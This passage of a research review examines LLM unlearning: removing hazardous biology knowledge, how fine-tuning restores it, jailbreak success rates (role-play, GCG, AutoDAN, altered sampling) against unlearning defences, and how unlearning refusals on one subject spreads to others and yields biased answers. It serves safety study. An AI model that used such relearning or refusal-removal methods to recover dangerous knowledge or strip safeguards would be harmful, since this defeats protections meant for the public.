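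Putting the new experts back for post-training accounts for much of the result. The router sends training text about biology to these experts, so removing them afterwards also removes many of the resulting changes. Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned the cleaned Qwen3.5 without putting the experts back, and its score rose to 63.0%, compared with 42.8% when they were put back. With the same RMU cleanup alone and no extra experts at any stage, it rose to 78.8%.

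### What REX costs and where it falls short

The public model loses a good deal of legitimate biology. Qwen3.5's score on MMLU's ten biology and health subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9% before post-training and recovered only to 72.8% after it. Its score on the other subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. A medical student would notice the loss in biology and health, which was about as large in the other two models.

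This damage may be part of the reason the removal lasts. In Intern-S2, the RMU cleanup alone left the biology and health subjects almost intact, at 85.8%, and fine-tuning then restored nearly all the hazardous knowledge. In Gemma 4, standard RMU damaged those subjects about as much as REX did, and 36% of its drop remained after fine-tuning, far more than in the other two models. Perhaps a model can rebuild the missing knowledge from related knowledge that remains, but these few comparisons can't establish that.

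REX also held up better on some models than on others. Intern-S2 rebounded from 29.6% to 55.0%, which undid nearly half of the removal. One reason may be that its routing was the least clean of the three, with about 20% of the weight on ordinary text still going to the new experts.

The 42.8% for Qwen3.5 applies to post-training by the developer, who has the extra experts. People who fine-tune the released model don't have them, and the closest test of their situation is the run without the experts, where the three models reached 63.0%, 64.6% and 55.7%. REX therefore protects a model better during the developer's own later training than during fine-tuning by other people.

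Removing the new experts before delivery could also interfere with refusal training. If the router sends dangerous biology questions to those experts, part of what the model learns about refusing them might be stored there and removed too. Jin and colleagues tested knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, but not refusals.

### Why harmless data can bring knowledge back

Fine-tuning on harmless text can restore unlearned knowledge, an effect called benign relearning. The 2025 paper on the BLUR benchmark attributed this to shared topics, so text about wizards, for example, would revive Harry Potter trivia. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that BLUR's data sets differed in size, and that the larger ones gave the model more training steps. When the runs had equal numbers of steps and were compared by their best scores, most of the advantage of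 on-topic text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, "lorem ipsum" filler restored the knowledge about as well as text about Harry did.

They propose that similar sentence structure matters more. They measured similarity by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one string into another, $d_{\text{Lev}}$, and dividing by the length of the longer string:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d_{\text{Lev}}(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

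The main experiment used Llama 2 7B and fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark. The model unlearned ten authors and was tested on whether it could still give an author's full name when given details such as the place and date of birth. One fine-tuning set had other questions about the same authors, with an average similarity to the test questions of 0.23. The other had questions asking for the names of different authors, worded like the test questions, with a similarity of 0.45.

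In one group of runs, the model recovered none of the names after fine-tuning on the first dataset and up to 80% after fine-tuning on the second, though neither dataset contained the missing names. Yoon, Hong and colleagues also gave the same fine-tuning to a model that had never been trained on data about the ten authors. It produced none of the names, so the unlearned model must have retained them.

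Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the standard wording of an answer. Nearly every forget-set answer to these questions follows a pattern such as "The full name of the author is ...", so the training suppresses those repeated words much more than the names. Later training on similar sentences restores the pattern, and the name comes back with it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues tested this by supplying the opening words of the answer. The unlearned model then completed it with the right name about 90% of the time, without retraining.

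This suggests a simple remedy, rewording the forget-set questions in many different ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning with the reworded questions, later training on the similar questions did not bring the names back. Supplying the opening words also stopped working. The model kept more of its other knowledge too, although its average score on the retain set was still only 0.31, compared with 0.16 without the rewording. The fine-tuning questions stayed the same and so resembled the reworded forget set much less, which means that fine-tuning questions matched to the new wording were not tested.

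Sentence structure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. TOFU's questions are unusually repetitive, so sentence patterns matter more there than they would in a collection of scientific papers. Yoon, Hong and colleagues ran a small test with a paper from the WMDP forget set, and text with the same sentence structure but nonsense content restored nearly all the lost answers. However, that text still named the enzyme the paper was about. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that training on related topics can strengthen the knowledge that unlearning left in place, but its theory covers only knowledge that the model learned through fine-tuning. Neither account clearly explains the results for REX's competitors, where the forget set consisted of biology papers and the later training used general instructions.

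### Unlearning compared with refusal-style training

Yoon, Hong and colleagues also compared gradient ascent and NPO with two ways of teaching the model not to answer. One trained it to say "I don't know", and the other used DPO to make it prefer a refusal. Both were quicker than unlearning to stop the model from giving the authors' names. But fine-tuning on the similar questions then brought back nearly all the names within a few steps. The models trained with gradient ascent or NPO recovered fewer of them.

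One would expect this result if refusal-style training leaves the knowledge intact. The comparison also puts such training at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the fine-tuning data consist of direct answers to the type of question the model had learned to decline. Even so, the result matters to developers who use "I don't know" training as an easy form of unlearning. A later round of harmless question answering could remove the protection, and nobody would notice unless they tested the original questions again.

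### Changes that are easy to reverse

A more general explanation is that unlearning mainly moves a model's hidden states in directions that relearning easily reverses. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded the feed-forward outputs of Llama 3.1 8B on forget-set text and ranked directions by how much the outputs varied along them. A few dominant directions, which many texts share, accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the model along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, while changes along the minor directions lasted better.

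With a linear approximation of training, they derive the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction $k$:

$$\text{recovered share}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose that relearning reverses 90% of the change along a dominant direction. In the same number of steps, it would reverse only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation assumes that the relearning data have the same dominant directions as the forget set, which is more certain for related text than for general instructions.

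Xiao and colleagues' method, MCU, removes the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss. To see whether unlearning lasts, they retrain the model on 80% of the forget material and test it on questions about the other 20%. The original model scored 64.0% on WMDP biology. RMU lowered this to 26.7%, but retraining raised it to 49.8%. Their best combination lowered the score to 22.8%, and retraining raised it to only 26.4%, so 91% of the reduction remained. Its MMLU score stayed within a point of the original model's.

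Most of that gain came from an earlier method, CIR, which removes dominant directions from the gradients. The best combination uses MLP Breaking as its unlearning loss, which makes feed-forward outputs as unlike the originals as possible. With MLP Breaking alone, the score returned to 58.8%. Adding only MCU made little difference (57.5%), while adding only CIR cut the score to 29.7%. These results come from one retraining test on an 8-billion-parameter model, so they can't be ranked against REX.

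### Resisting relearning without blocking all learning

Some defences simulate later training. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the unlearned model until the lost answers begin to return, records the change in the weights, and trains the original model to keep the answers suppressed even after such a change. However, a model can easily do well on tests of whether later training restores knowledge by becoming bad at learning anything.

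Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, show that this happens. If $\theta$ is the defended model, $\theta_0$ the model before the defence, and $\Delta$ the recorded change, their method, UMU, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_F(\theta+\Delta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_R}\,\text{KL}\left(\pi_{\theta_0+\Delta}\,\Vert\,\pi_{\theta+\Delta}\right)$$

The first term is the usual unlearning loss, applied after the change. The second compares the two models' predictions on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. $\Delta$ appears on both sides of the comparison because, without it on the reference side, the loss would penalize everything the model learned from the rehearsal and train the model to undo it.

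Li, Tao and colleagues tested whether later training restores unlearned knowledge, using gradient difference on Llama 3.2 3B and TOFU. Retraining on a tenth of the forget set raised the score on the remaining forgotten answers from 19.3 to 45.4. The score reached only 25.0 with UMU and 23.9 with an unchanged reference, which looks slightly better because less knowledge returned. But when they then taught the models to classify news stories, the version with the unchanged reference got 78.9% right, compared with 82.0% for plain gradient difference and 85.2% for UMU. A model whose defence hinders new learning might also learn refusals poorly, though they didn't test that.

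UMU helped less with RMU. On the same benchmark, retraining raised an RMU model's score from 14.0 to 88.0, and with UMU the final score was still 52.3. Training on harmless instructions could also restore unlearned knowledge. In a test on facts about real people that the model had learned in pretraining, training on 1,000 general instructions raised the score of a model unlearned with gradient difference from zero to 33.3%. UMU limited the score to 9.9%.

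Sharpness-aware training, an older defence, looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the unlearning. Xiao and colleagues found its benefits inconsistent, and in tests by Li, Tao and colleagues, models unlearned with NPO usually recovered more knowledge with it than without it. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) gets better results with an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every weight separately. This optimiser reduced recovery for every unlearning loss it was tested with, and models unlearned with NPO recovered the least.

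How well NPO's unlearning lasts depends heavily on the test. The unlearned knowledge barely returned in the TOFU experiments or in the three large models, where NPO had removed little. But *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) applied NPO to the biology part of WMDP in Zephyr-7B, where accuracy rose from 26% to 51% after three passes of retraining on forget-set samples. The paper proposes a defence that it says prevents this recovery. Such claims are hard to compare because studies of resistance to tampering use different attacks, threat models and measures, as *TamperBench* (2026) notes.

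### What developers can rely on so far

Broader assessments from 2026 are mostly negative. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the effects of the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Proud and Fram tested existing methods on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (November 2026). They found none that removed a capability selectively, withstood later attacks and left neighbouring skills intact.

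Ordinary training can leave an unlearned model vulnerable to attacks. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that makes a model forget nearly everything outside its intended use. After the model was fine-tuned on just 400 general instruction examples, attacks on it succeeded about 40% of the time. The paper recommends the method only for models that will receive no further training.

Even perfect removal would not guarantee that a model is slow to relearn the data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs examples in which a model contains no information about the removed data at release but can learn it in a single training step. Similarly, the model that had never seen TOFU's ten authors couldn't recover their names from unrelated questions, but it could presumably have learned them quickly if someone had supplied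 them.

A developer who controls the model can also repeat unlearning when it fades. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, compute an unlearning update that lowers the probability of forget-set text while changing predictions on the retain set as little as possible. Fine-tuning weakens its effect, as with other methods, but the developer can save the update and add it to the weights again after each round of training. The saved update often still worked on the fine-tuned model. Reapplying it takes much less compute than unlearning from scratch, and a company that lets customers fine-tune its models could do it automatically. This doesn't protect weights that are already public, since a person who wants the knowledge back won't reapply the update.

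## Whether edits and unlearning weaken refusals

Developers often edit a chat model, or make it unlearn something, after it has already learned to refuse harmful requests. The effect on refusals depends on what the edit or unlearning targets. Unlearning dangerous knowledge makes harmful answers less likely, so it might strengthen refusals. Unlearning refusals on one subject, for example to build a tool for security researchers, can also remove refusals on other subjects. Editing facts normally doesn't involve refusals, so it could damage them only by changing weights that refusals also depend on.

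### Unlearning harmful answers to make a model safer

An early attempt, *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), applied gradient ascent to pairs of harmful questions and answers. The rate of harmful answers fell to nearly zero, even on harmful questions not in the training data. But the model replied with nonsense instead of refusals, because nothing in the training showed it how to reply well.

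Later work starts from models that already refuse and tries to make them harder to jailbreak. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, propose a method called CKU. They score the weights in the feed-forward networks by how much the model's answers to ordinary instructions depend on them, then freeze the top 80%. They train the rest by gradient ascent on harmful answers to 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard set, and give the loss a floor:

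$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CKU}}=\max\left(0,\ \lambda+\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}\right)$$

Training stops once $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}$, the average log-probability of the harmful answers, falls to $-\lambda$. Li, Shi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.5. If the average is per token, a typical token in a harmful answer has a probability of about 22% when training stops. Values of $\lambda$ below 1 had no effect, probably because the original model already met the target.

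The table shows how often jailbreaks of Llama 3 8B succeeded, and the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10. GAM is the gradient ascent method from 2023, and RSFT is a fine-tuning defence that does not use unlearning.

| Test | Original | GAM | RSFT | CKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, a role-play prompt | 3.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GCG, using ready-made strings | 9.0% | 5.6% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
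| AutoDAN, an automated prompt search | 18.7% | 22.7% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Altered sampling, with a system prompt | 17% | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| Altered sampling, without one | 91% | 82% | 77% | 69% |
| MT-Bench | 8.26 | 7.63 | 7.44 | 8.14 |

CKU resisted jailbreaks about as well as RSFT and did less damage to the model's conversational ability. Average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests fell by less than a tenth of a point. But when attackers changed how the model samples its words and left out the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), 69% of attempts succeeded.

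GAM made two of the attacks more successful, so it may have weakened some refusals. However, the same two attacks succeeded less often than before on new requests about similar subjects. The scoring may also explain the increase, because Li, Shi and colleagues count every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so gibberish would count as one.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, want the effect to survive later training. They argue that unlearning often leaves harmful knowledge in place and recruits idle weights to suppress it, and that a little fine-tuning can undo this suppression. Their method, FDCU, scales the gradient ascent update $g$ separately for each weight:

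$$\Delta\theta=\frac{1}{1+\alpha f}\odot\frac{1}{1+\beta h}\odot g$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying weight by weight. The value $f$ is large for weights that matter for general ability, and $h$ is 1 for weights that do not currently help produce the harmful text and 0 for the others. With $\beta=20$, updates to weights with $h=1$ shrink to 1/21 of their size, so most of the change has to come from weights that help produce the harmful text.

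Li, Li and colleagues tested FDCU on jailbreak prompts. They measured the refusal rate and had a language model rate the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5:

| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, FDCU | Harm score, original | Harm score, FDCU | MMLU, original | MMLU, FDCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9% | 91.0% | 2.67 | 1.23 | 59.1% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.6% | 93.9% | 2.19 | 1.16 | 66.6% | 65.8% |
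| Qwen3-8B | 67.4% | 89.1% | 2.46 | 1.31 | 76.9% | 76.3% |

After retraining on part of the forget set, Llama 3 8B still refused 91.7% of the time with FDCU and 80.3% with CKU. With CIR, which removes dominant directions from the gradients, it refused 91.5% of the time. The same retraining weakened ordinary refusals too, lowering the original model's refusal rate from 79.6% to 70.7%.

### Problems with counting refusals

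Li, Li and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "However", "illegal" and "It's important to". A harmful answer can easily contain one of these. The original Llama 3 8B had a reported average harm score of 2.19. If every counted refusal had scored 1, the average could not have exceeded 1.82, even if every other reply had scored 5, so some of the counted refusals must have been at least partly compliant. The harm score is better evidence here, and it also improved.

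A more serious gap is that neither study tested over-refusal. A model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score in both, and multiple-choice tests like MMLU would not expose it, since they only compare the probabilities of the answers. Li, Shi and colleagues report that scores and reply lengths barely changed on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests. Llama 3 8B scored 32.3 before CKU and 32.1 after. That makes widespread over-refusal unlikely, but a developer still wouldn't know how the model treats harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

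Both studies also leave open whether removing a body of dangerous knowledge affects refusals. CKU makes harmful answers less likely, much as DPO does with rejected replies, but Li, Shi and colleagues do not test whether the model still has the knowledge. Li, Li and colleagues do test for dangerous knowledge, using WMDP, and FDCU lowered Llama 3 8B's biology score to 31.9%. But they trained those models with a different loss from the one in the jailbreak experiment, and did not report refusals for them.

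### Unlearning refusals on one subject

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, used unlearning for the opposite purpose, to test whether a developer could switch off refusals on one subject and keep the rest. Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.

They applied NPO to the refusals of two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. One experiment targeted cybersecurity, and the other targeted physical safety, which includes requests such as how to build a bomb. They then measured refusals on seven subjects. For bias and toxicity, the score is the share of replies free of biased or toxic content, whether or not the model refused.

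| Subject | Mistral, original | Mistral, cybersecurity target | Mistral, physical safety target | Qwen, original | Qwen, cybersecurity target | Qwen, physical safety target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 93.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| Physical safety | 94.0% | 64.0% | 36.6% | 98.0% | 91.0% | 18.3% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 100% | 94.5% | 62.0% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99.0% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% | 71.0% |
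| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 39.6% | 16.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 33.3% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 28.0% | 9.5% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 25.0% |
| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 23.7% | 16.7% | 35.0% | 24.6% | 7.0% |

Spillover was limited when cybersecurity was the target. Mistral lost 30 points on physical safety but no more than about 6 on anything else. Mushtaq and colleagues describe Qwen's behaviour as similar, but Qwen lost only 7 points on physical safety and 10 on sensitive content.

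Targeting physical safety did far more damage. Both models ended up refusing cybersecurity requests at a lower rate than physical safety requests. They also gave more biased answers. In one published example, a user mentions a Buddhist friend and a Muslim friend and asks which is a religious extremist. The original Qwen rejects the premise, while the retrained one suggests that it might be the Muslim friend.

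None of this showed up in the MMLU scores, which fell by no more than two points. This is partly because Mushtaq and colleagues kept only versions that had lost less than 3% on a sample of MMLU subjects. Still, a model can pass a strict MMLU check after losing most of its refusals on a subject that nobody meant to change.

They also measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming wording. When physical safety was the target, the over-refusal rate fell from 51.5% to 10.5% for Qwen and from 42.0% to 34.5% for Mistral. The original rates are surprisingly high, perhaps because they include refusals of the unsafe prompts that XSTest also contains.

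### Why the damage spread

Mushtaq and colleagues propose that the affected subjects are entangled inside the model. For each target, they collected hidden states from 200 prompts and found the main direction along which these varied. They then checked how closely the hidden states for other subjects aligned with that direction. They used layer 5 because earlier work suggests that the early to middle layers begin to determine whether a model refuses.

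In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to the physical safety prompts, while the physical safety direction overlapped with every other subject. This matches the pattern of lost refusals, but it is only a correlation based on two targets. It also doesn't explain why Mistral's toxicity score hardly changed when physical safety was the target.

Shared wording may be part of the cause. The TOFU experiments showed that unlearning tends to suppress stock phrases, and refusals on all subjects use them. If the model becomes less likely to begin a reply with "I'm sorry, but I can't", it may stop refusing on any subject. This can't be the whole explanation either, because answers to bias questions also got much worse, and good answers to those questions often contain no such phrase.

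The longer Qwen was trained on physical safety, the more the first word of its replies changed on the other subjects. Stopping training early would therefore probably limit this spillover, but it would also leave more of the targeted refusals in place.

### How far retain data restored the refusals

Mushtaq and colleagues then repeated the physical safety experiment with a retain set containing ordinary instructions and equal numbers of refusals on each of the other subjects. They tried three ratios of forget data to retain data and reported the best results.

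Mistral's cybersecurity refusals recovered completely, from 10.0% to 69.5%, slightly above the original rate. Its bias score rose only from 39.5% to 56.5%, so the retain data restored 30% of what it had lost:

$$\frac{56.5-39.5}{96.5-39.5}\approx 0.30$$

By the same calculation, Qwen recovered 53% of its loss on cybersecurity, 21% on bias and none on privacy. The paper's abstract overstates the recovery when it describes the refusals as "largely, if not fully" restored. The body of the paper more accurately calls the results mixed.

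The retain set included examples from every subject later tested for damage. If a developer's retain set leaves out a subject, the model might recover less there, and the developer would have to test that subject to detect the loss.

### Editing a harmful answer into the model

The best-known warning that edits can weaken refusals is *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* by Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024). They used ROME to make a single edit to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, then asked it other harmful questions. They had GPT-4 judge whether the answers were unethical.

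Across six sensitive topics, the average share of unethical answers to questions on the edited topic rose from 28% to 59% after editing. Conspiracy theories had the largest increase, from 20% to 67%, and weapons technology ended with the highest share, at 74%. For questions on topics other than the edited one, the average rose only from 31% to 34%. The MMLU score stayed at 47%.

Each of these edits taught the model a real answer to a harmful question rather than correcting an ordinary fact, so it directly opposed the refusal training. Making such edits is therefore closer to unlearning refusals, as in the earlier experiments, than to updating the name of a prime minister. The spillover was also much narrower than the one Mushtaq and colleagues found for physical safety.

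The size of the effect depends on the editing method and the measure. Hazra and colleagues emphasise the share of answers that went from ethical to unethical, which averaged 33% with ROME and 21% with MEMIT. But some answers changed in the other direction, so the overall share of unethical answers rose only from 28% to 35% with MEMIT. ROME edits to the chat version of Mistral 7B raised it from 30% to 33%, which could be mostly noise.

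### Editing harmless facts

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) is closer to ordinary editing because it used the harmless false statements in CounterFact. It concludes that even a few dozen edits can compromise a model's safety. After 50 ROME edits, for example, the chat version of Llama 2 7B fell from 30.2% to 25.0% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and from 51.8% to 49.6% on ToxiGen, which tests whether it recognises hate speech.

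Neither TruthfulQA nor ToxiGen measures refusals. The evaluation compares the probabilities the model assigns to preset answers, so a model that can no longer write a sentence can still get a normal score. After 100 edits, the model was useless, with an MMLU score of 0.07%, yet it scored 29.7% on TruthfulQA and 51.4% on ToxiGen, almost the same as before any editing.

Suresh and Hariharan tested refusals while making up to 10,000 factual edits with AlphaEdit. After every thousand edits, they ran XSTest and scored whether the model refused the unsafe prompts and answered the harmless ones. Llama 3 8B's score was stable until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. Three other models started with lower scores, which changed little apart from an initial drop in two of them. Two of the three, GPT-J and GPT2-XL, never had refusal training, so they had few refusals to lose.

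The later drop in Llama 3 8B looks like general damage, because its score on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1 over the same 10,000 edits. After 5,000 edits, about half of them no longer worked, so a developer would already have good reason to reject the model. The more useful result is that its XSTest score held steady over the first few thousand edits, while the edits still worked.

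Even this is only moderately reassuring. The XSTest score combines two kinds of error, so fewer refusals of harmless prompts could mask fewer refusals of unsafe ones. Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models sometimes produced incoherent text, and they couldn't tell whether the editing or the software caused this. The drop on HarmBench with SDF was small, but that experiment implanted false instructions on topics the model normally refuses to discuss, so it doesn't test harmless edits either.

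### What carries over to unlearning knowledge

The direct evidence is strongest for unlearning refusals. Mushtaq and colleagues measured refusals on seven subjects before and after unlearning, in two models, and found large losses on subjects they had not targeted. For factual edits, the only direct evidence is the XSTest experiment, which suggests that a few thousand harmless edits do little to weaken refusals. There is almost no direct evidence on unlearning a dangerous field such as virology. The closest studies are CKU and FDCU, but their refusal results come from models trained against harmful answers. Studies that removed WMDP knowledge from chat models, including those of Kolbeinsson and colleagues and Jin and colleagues, did not measure refusals.

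The results on unlearning refusals should not be used to fill this gap. NPO lowers the probability of whatever is in the forget set. When that set contains refusals, the training is meant to remove them, and the spillover is the same effect going further than intended, but when it contains biology papers, no term in the loss lowers the probability of refusals.

Mushtaq and colleagues compared unlearning with ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers and found that the damage spread to other subjects in much the same way. This suggests that the spillover comes from overriding refusals, by whatever method, and isn't a general side effect of unlearning.

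Unlearning harmful answers on one topic can also make a model safer on others. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) describes a "ripple effect", in which a model that unlearned harmful answers about theft also became less likely to explain how to build a bomb. The shared structure that spreads a loss of refusals might therefore also spread safety gains when the forget set contains harmful answers.

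Removing knowledge could still weaken refusals. RMU, for example, scrambles the hidden states on hazardous text, and the model may need those states to recognise that a request is dangerous. It might then reply with nonsense where it used to refuse. This may not matter much on the unlearned subject, since the model has little left to reveal. The greater risk is on neighbouring subjects, where the model could keep its knowledge but lose some of its ability to recognise a harmful request. How likely this is may also depend on how the model learned to refuse.

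## How earlier training order changes the result of unlearning

The effect of unlearning also depends on the order of a model's earlier training. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same model on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied identical unlearning to each copy. The results differed widely. Unlearning always came last in this experiment, whereas Kolbeinsson and colleagues' order sensitivity compares editing before unlearning with editing after it.

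### Retrain equivalence and local unlearning

Retrain equivalence is a version of the strict standard for unlearning. The unlearned model $\theta_u$ should make nearly the same predictions as $\theta_r$, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Yu and colleagues measure the average squared distance between the two models' predictions on $m$ test inputs, and require it to stay below a small tolerance $\varepsilon$:

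$$d(\theta_u,\theta_r)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert \text{Pred}(\theta_u,x_i)-\text{Pred}(\theta_r,x_i)\rVert^2\le\varepsilon$$

An unlearning method is local if it needs only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO are all local. They take little compute because their running time depends on the size of the forget set and not on the trillions of tokens in the rest of the training data.

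The definition of retrain equivalence includes which data a model learned from but not the order. But developers train in stages, and two models trained on the same data in different orders can end up with different weights. A local method has to bring both to the same target without any information about the order.

### Why a small difference grows

Yu and colleagues prove their theorem for linear regression with more weights than data points. Many sets of weights then fit the data equally well, and the order of training influences which of them the model ends up with. Training has two stages, on datasets A and B, and each stage minimises

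$$\lVert X\theta-y\rVert^2+\mu\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2$$

where $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ is the result of the previous stage and $\mu$ sets how strongly the weights stay near it. Training on A and then B almost always gives different weights from training on B and then A.

Both models then unlearn the same $k$ examples, with inputs $X_U$ and answers $y_U$, by gradient ascent with step size $\eta$:

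$$\theta_t=(I+M)\,\theta_{t-1}-b,\qquad M=\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}X_U,\qquad b=\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}y_U$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the weights as they are. The term $b$ is the same for both models, because both are unlearning the same answers, so subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels it. The gap $\Delta_t$ between their weights therefore follows

$$\Delta_t=(I+M)\,\Delta_{t-1}=(I+M)^t\,\Delta_0$$

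Multiplying by $I+M$ widens the gap in the directions spanned by the forget-set inputs and leaves it unchanged in all others, so the gap never shrinks.

For a model with one weight and a forget set with one data point, $x=1$, a step size of 0.05 gives $M=2\times0.05\times1=0.1$, so the gap grows by a factor of 1.1 at every step. After 50 steps, a gap of 0.01 becomes $0.01\times1.1^{50}\approx1.17$. The two models' predictions at $x=1$ are also 1.17 apart, so at least one of them must differ from the retrained model's prediction by more than 0.58. The theorem doesn't rule out that the other one matches.

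Some of this growth occurs because gradient ascent increases the error without limit. In the same example, the distance between each model's prediction and the answer it should forget also grows by 10% per step. A model that starts 0.1 away from that answer ends up 11.7 away, ten times the gap between the two models. Long runs of gradient ascent ruin any model, so in practice it matters more whether models diverge from each other within the first few steps. The theorem isn't enough to determine whether language models do.

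The order matters because training happens in stages. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) covers a case where order has no effect, because ridge regression fits all the retained data at once. The solution is $(S+\gamma I)^{-1}G$, where $S$ and $G$ are sums over the data and $\gamma$ is a constant. Sums don't depend on order, so subtracting an example's terms from $S$ and $G$ and solving again gives exactly the model that retraining without that example would give. But this works only for a final layer on top of a frozen network.

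### Four training stages in four orders

For the language-model experiment, Yu and colleagues used five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. Every copy went through four stages:

- 4,000 general instructions with responses
- 4,000 questions and answers about TOFU's invented authors
- 8,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset
- 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests, all beginning with the same apology

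The other three stages stayed in the order listed here, while the refusal stage came first, second, third or last. The team then made a single pass of unlearning over the refusals. Without the refusal stage, all four copies would have had identical training, so they share one target, a model retrained on only the other three stages. Yu and colleagues didn't train that model, so the results show how far the copies diverge from each other but not which comes closest to the target.

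The forget score is the drop in the average log probability of the apology and 20 rephrasings of it. A higher score means more forgetting:

| Refusal stage | Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent | Llama 3.1 8B, NPO | Llama 3.1 8B, SimNPO | Qwen2.5 14B, gradient ascent | Qwen2.5 14B, SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
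| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.9 | 1.0 |

With natural logarithms, a drop of 2.9 divides a typical probability by about 18, and a drop of 14.9 divides it by nearly three million. Qwen's negative score means the refusal phrases became more likely on average, perhaps because probability moved from the original apology to its rephrasings.

The side effects also varied with training order. After gradient ascent, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 6 percentage points if the refusals had come first and fell by 23 if they had come third. For Llama 2 13B, the change ranged from 12 to 36 points. Taken at face value, the Llama 2 changes are improvements, which is a strange result of unlearning refusals, so how much they vary is more informative than their direction.

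Testing a model before unlearning may not show how unlearning will affect it. For both Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, two copies of the model made nearly identical predictions on the unlearned and retained prompts before unlearning, then diverged during it.

### The recency effect

Unlearning was usually slowest when the model had learned the refusals last. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. They mention one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, but their published scores contain two, both for Qwen models with SimNPO. In both, the copy that forgot the refusals least was the one that had learned them first.

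Slower unlearning often did less damage to other knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent changed the average log probability of the correct TOFU answers by 0.7 when refusal training came last and by 2.5 when it came first. But the change per unit of forgetting was no smaller when refusal training came last (0.23, compared with 0.17). Unlearning for longer to reach the same amount of forgetting could therefore do at least as much damage. At a higher learning rate, the copy of Qwen2.5 1.5B with refusal training last was the slowest to forget and the most damaged.

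The cause of the recency effect is unknown. Perhaps a model fits its latest training data especially closely, and any later stage weakens that fit. Yu and colleagues suspect that lowering the learning rate at the end of training contributes. They found the effect with two learning-rate schedules, but both lower the rate at the end, so this result doesn't rule out their explanation.

A model's hidden states contain traces of when the model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six similar datasets in turn. They could then use a simple classifier on the hidden states to distinguish early from late material about 90% of the time. This doesn't show that the traces slow unlearning.

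Despite the recency effect, older knowledge is sometimes harder to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tests models that process images and text, comparing real faces and landmarks learned in pretraining with invented ones learned in later fine-tuning. Unlearning removed the newer knowledge much faster. The paper suggests that pretrained knowledge may be more entangled with everything else the model knows. Most hazardous knowledge in a language model probably comes from pretraining too, so for weapons topics this comparison may be a better guide than the recency effect.

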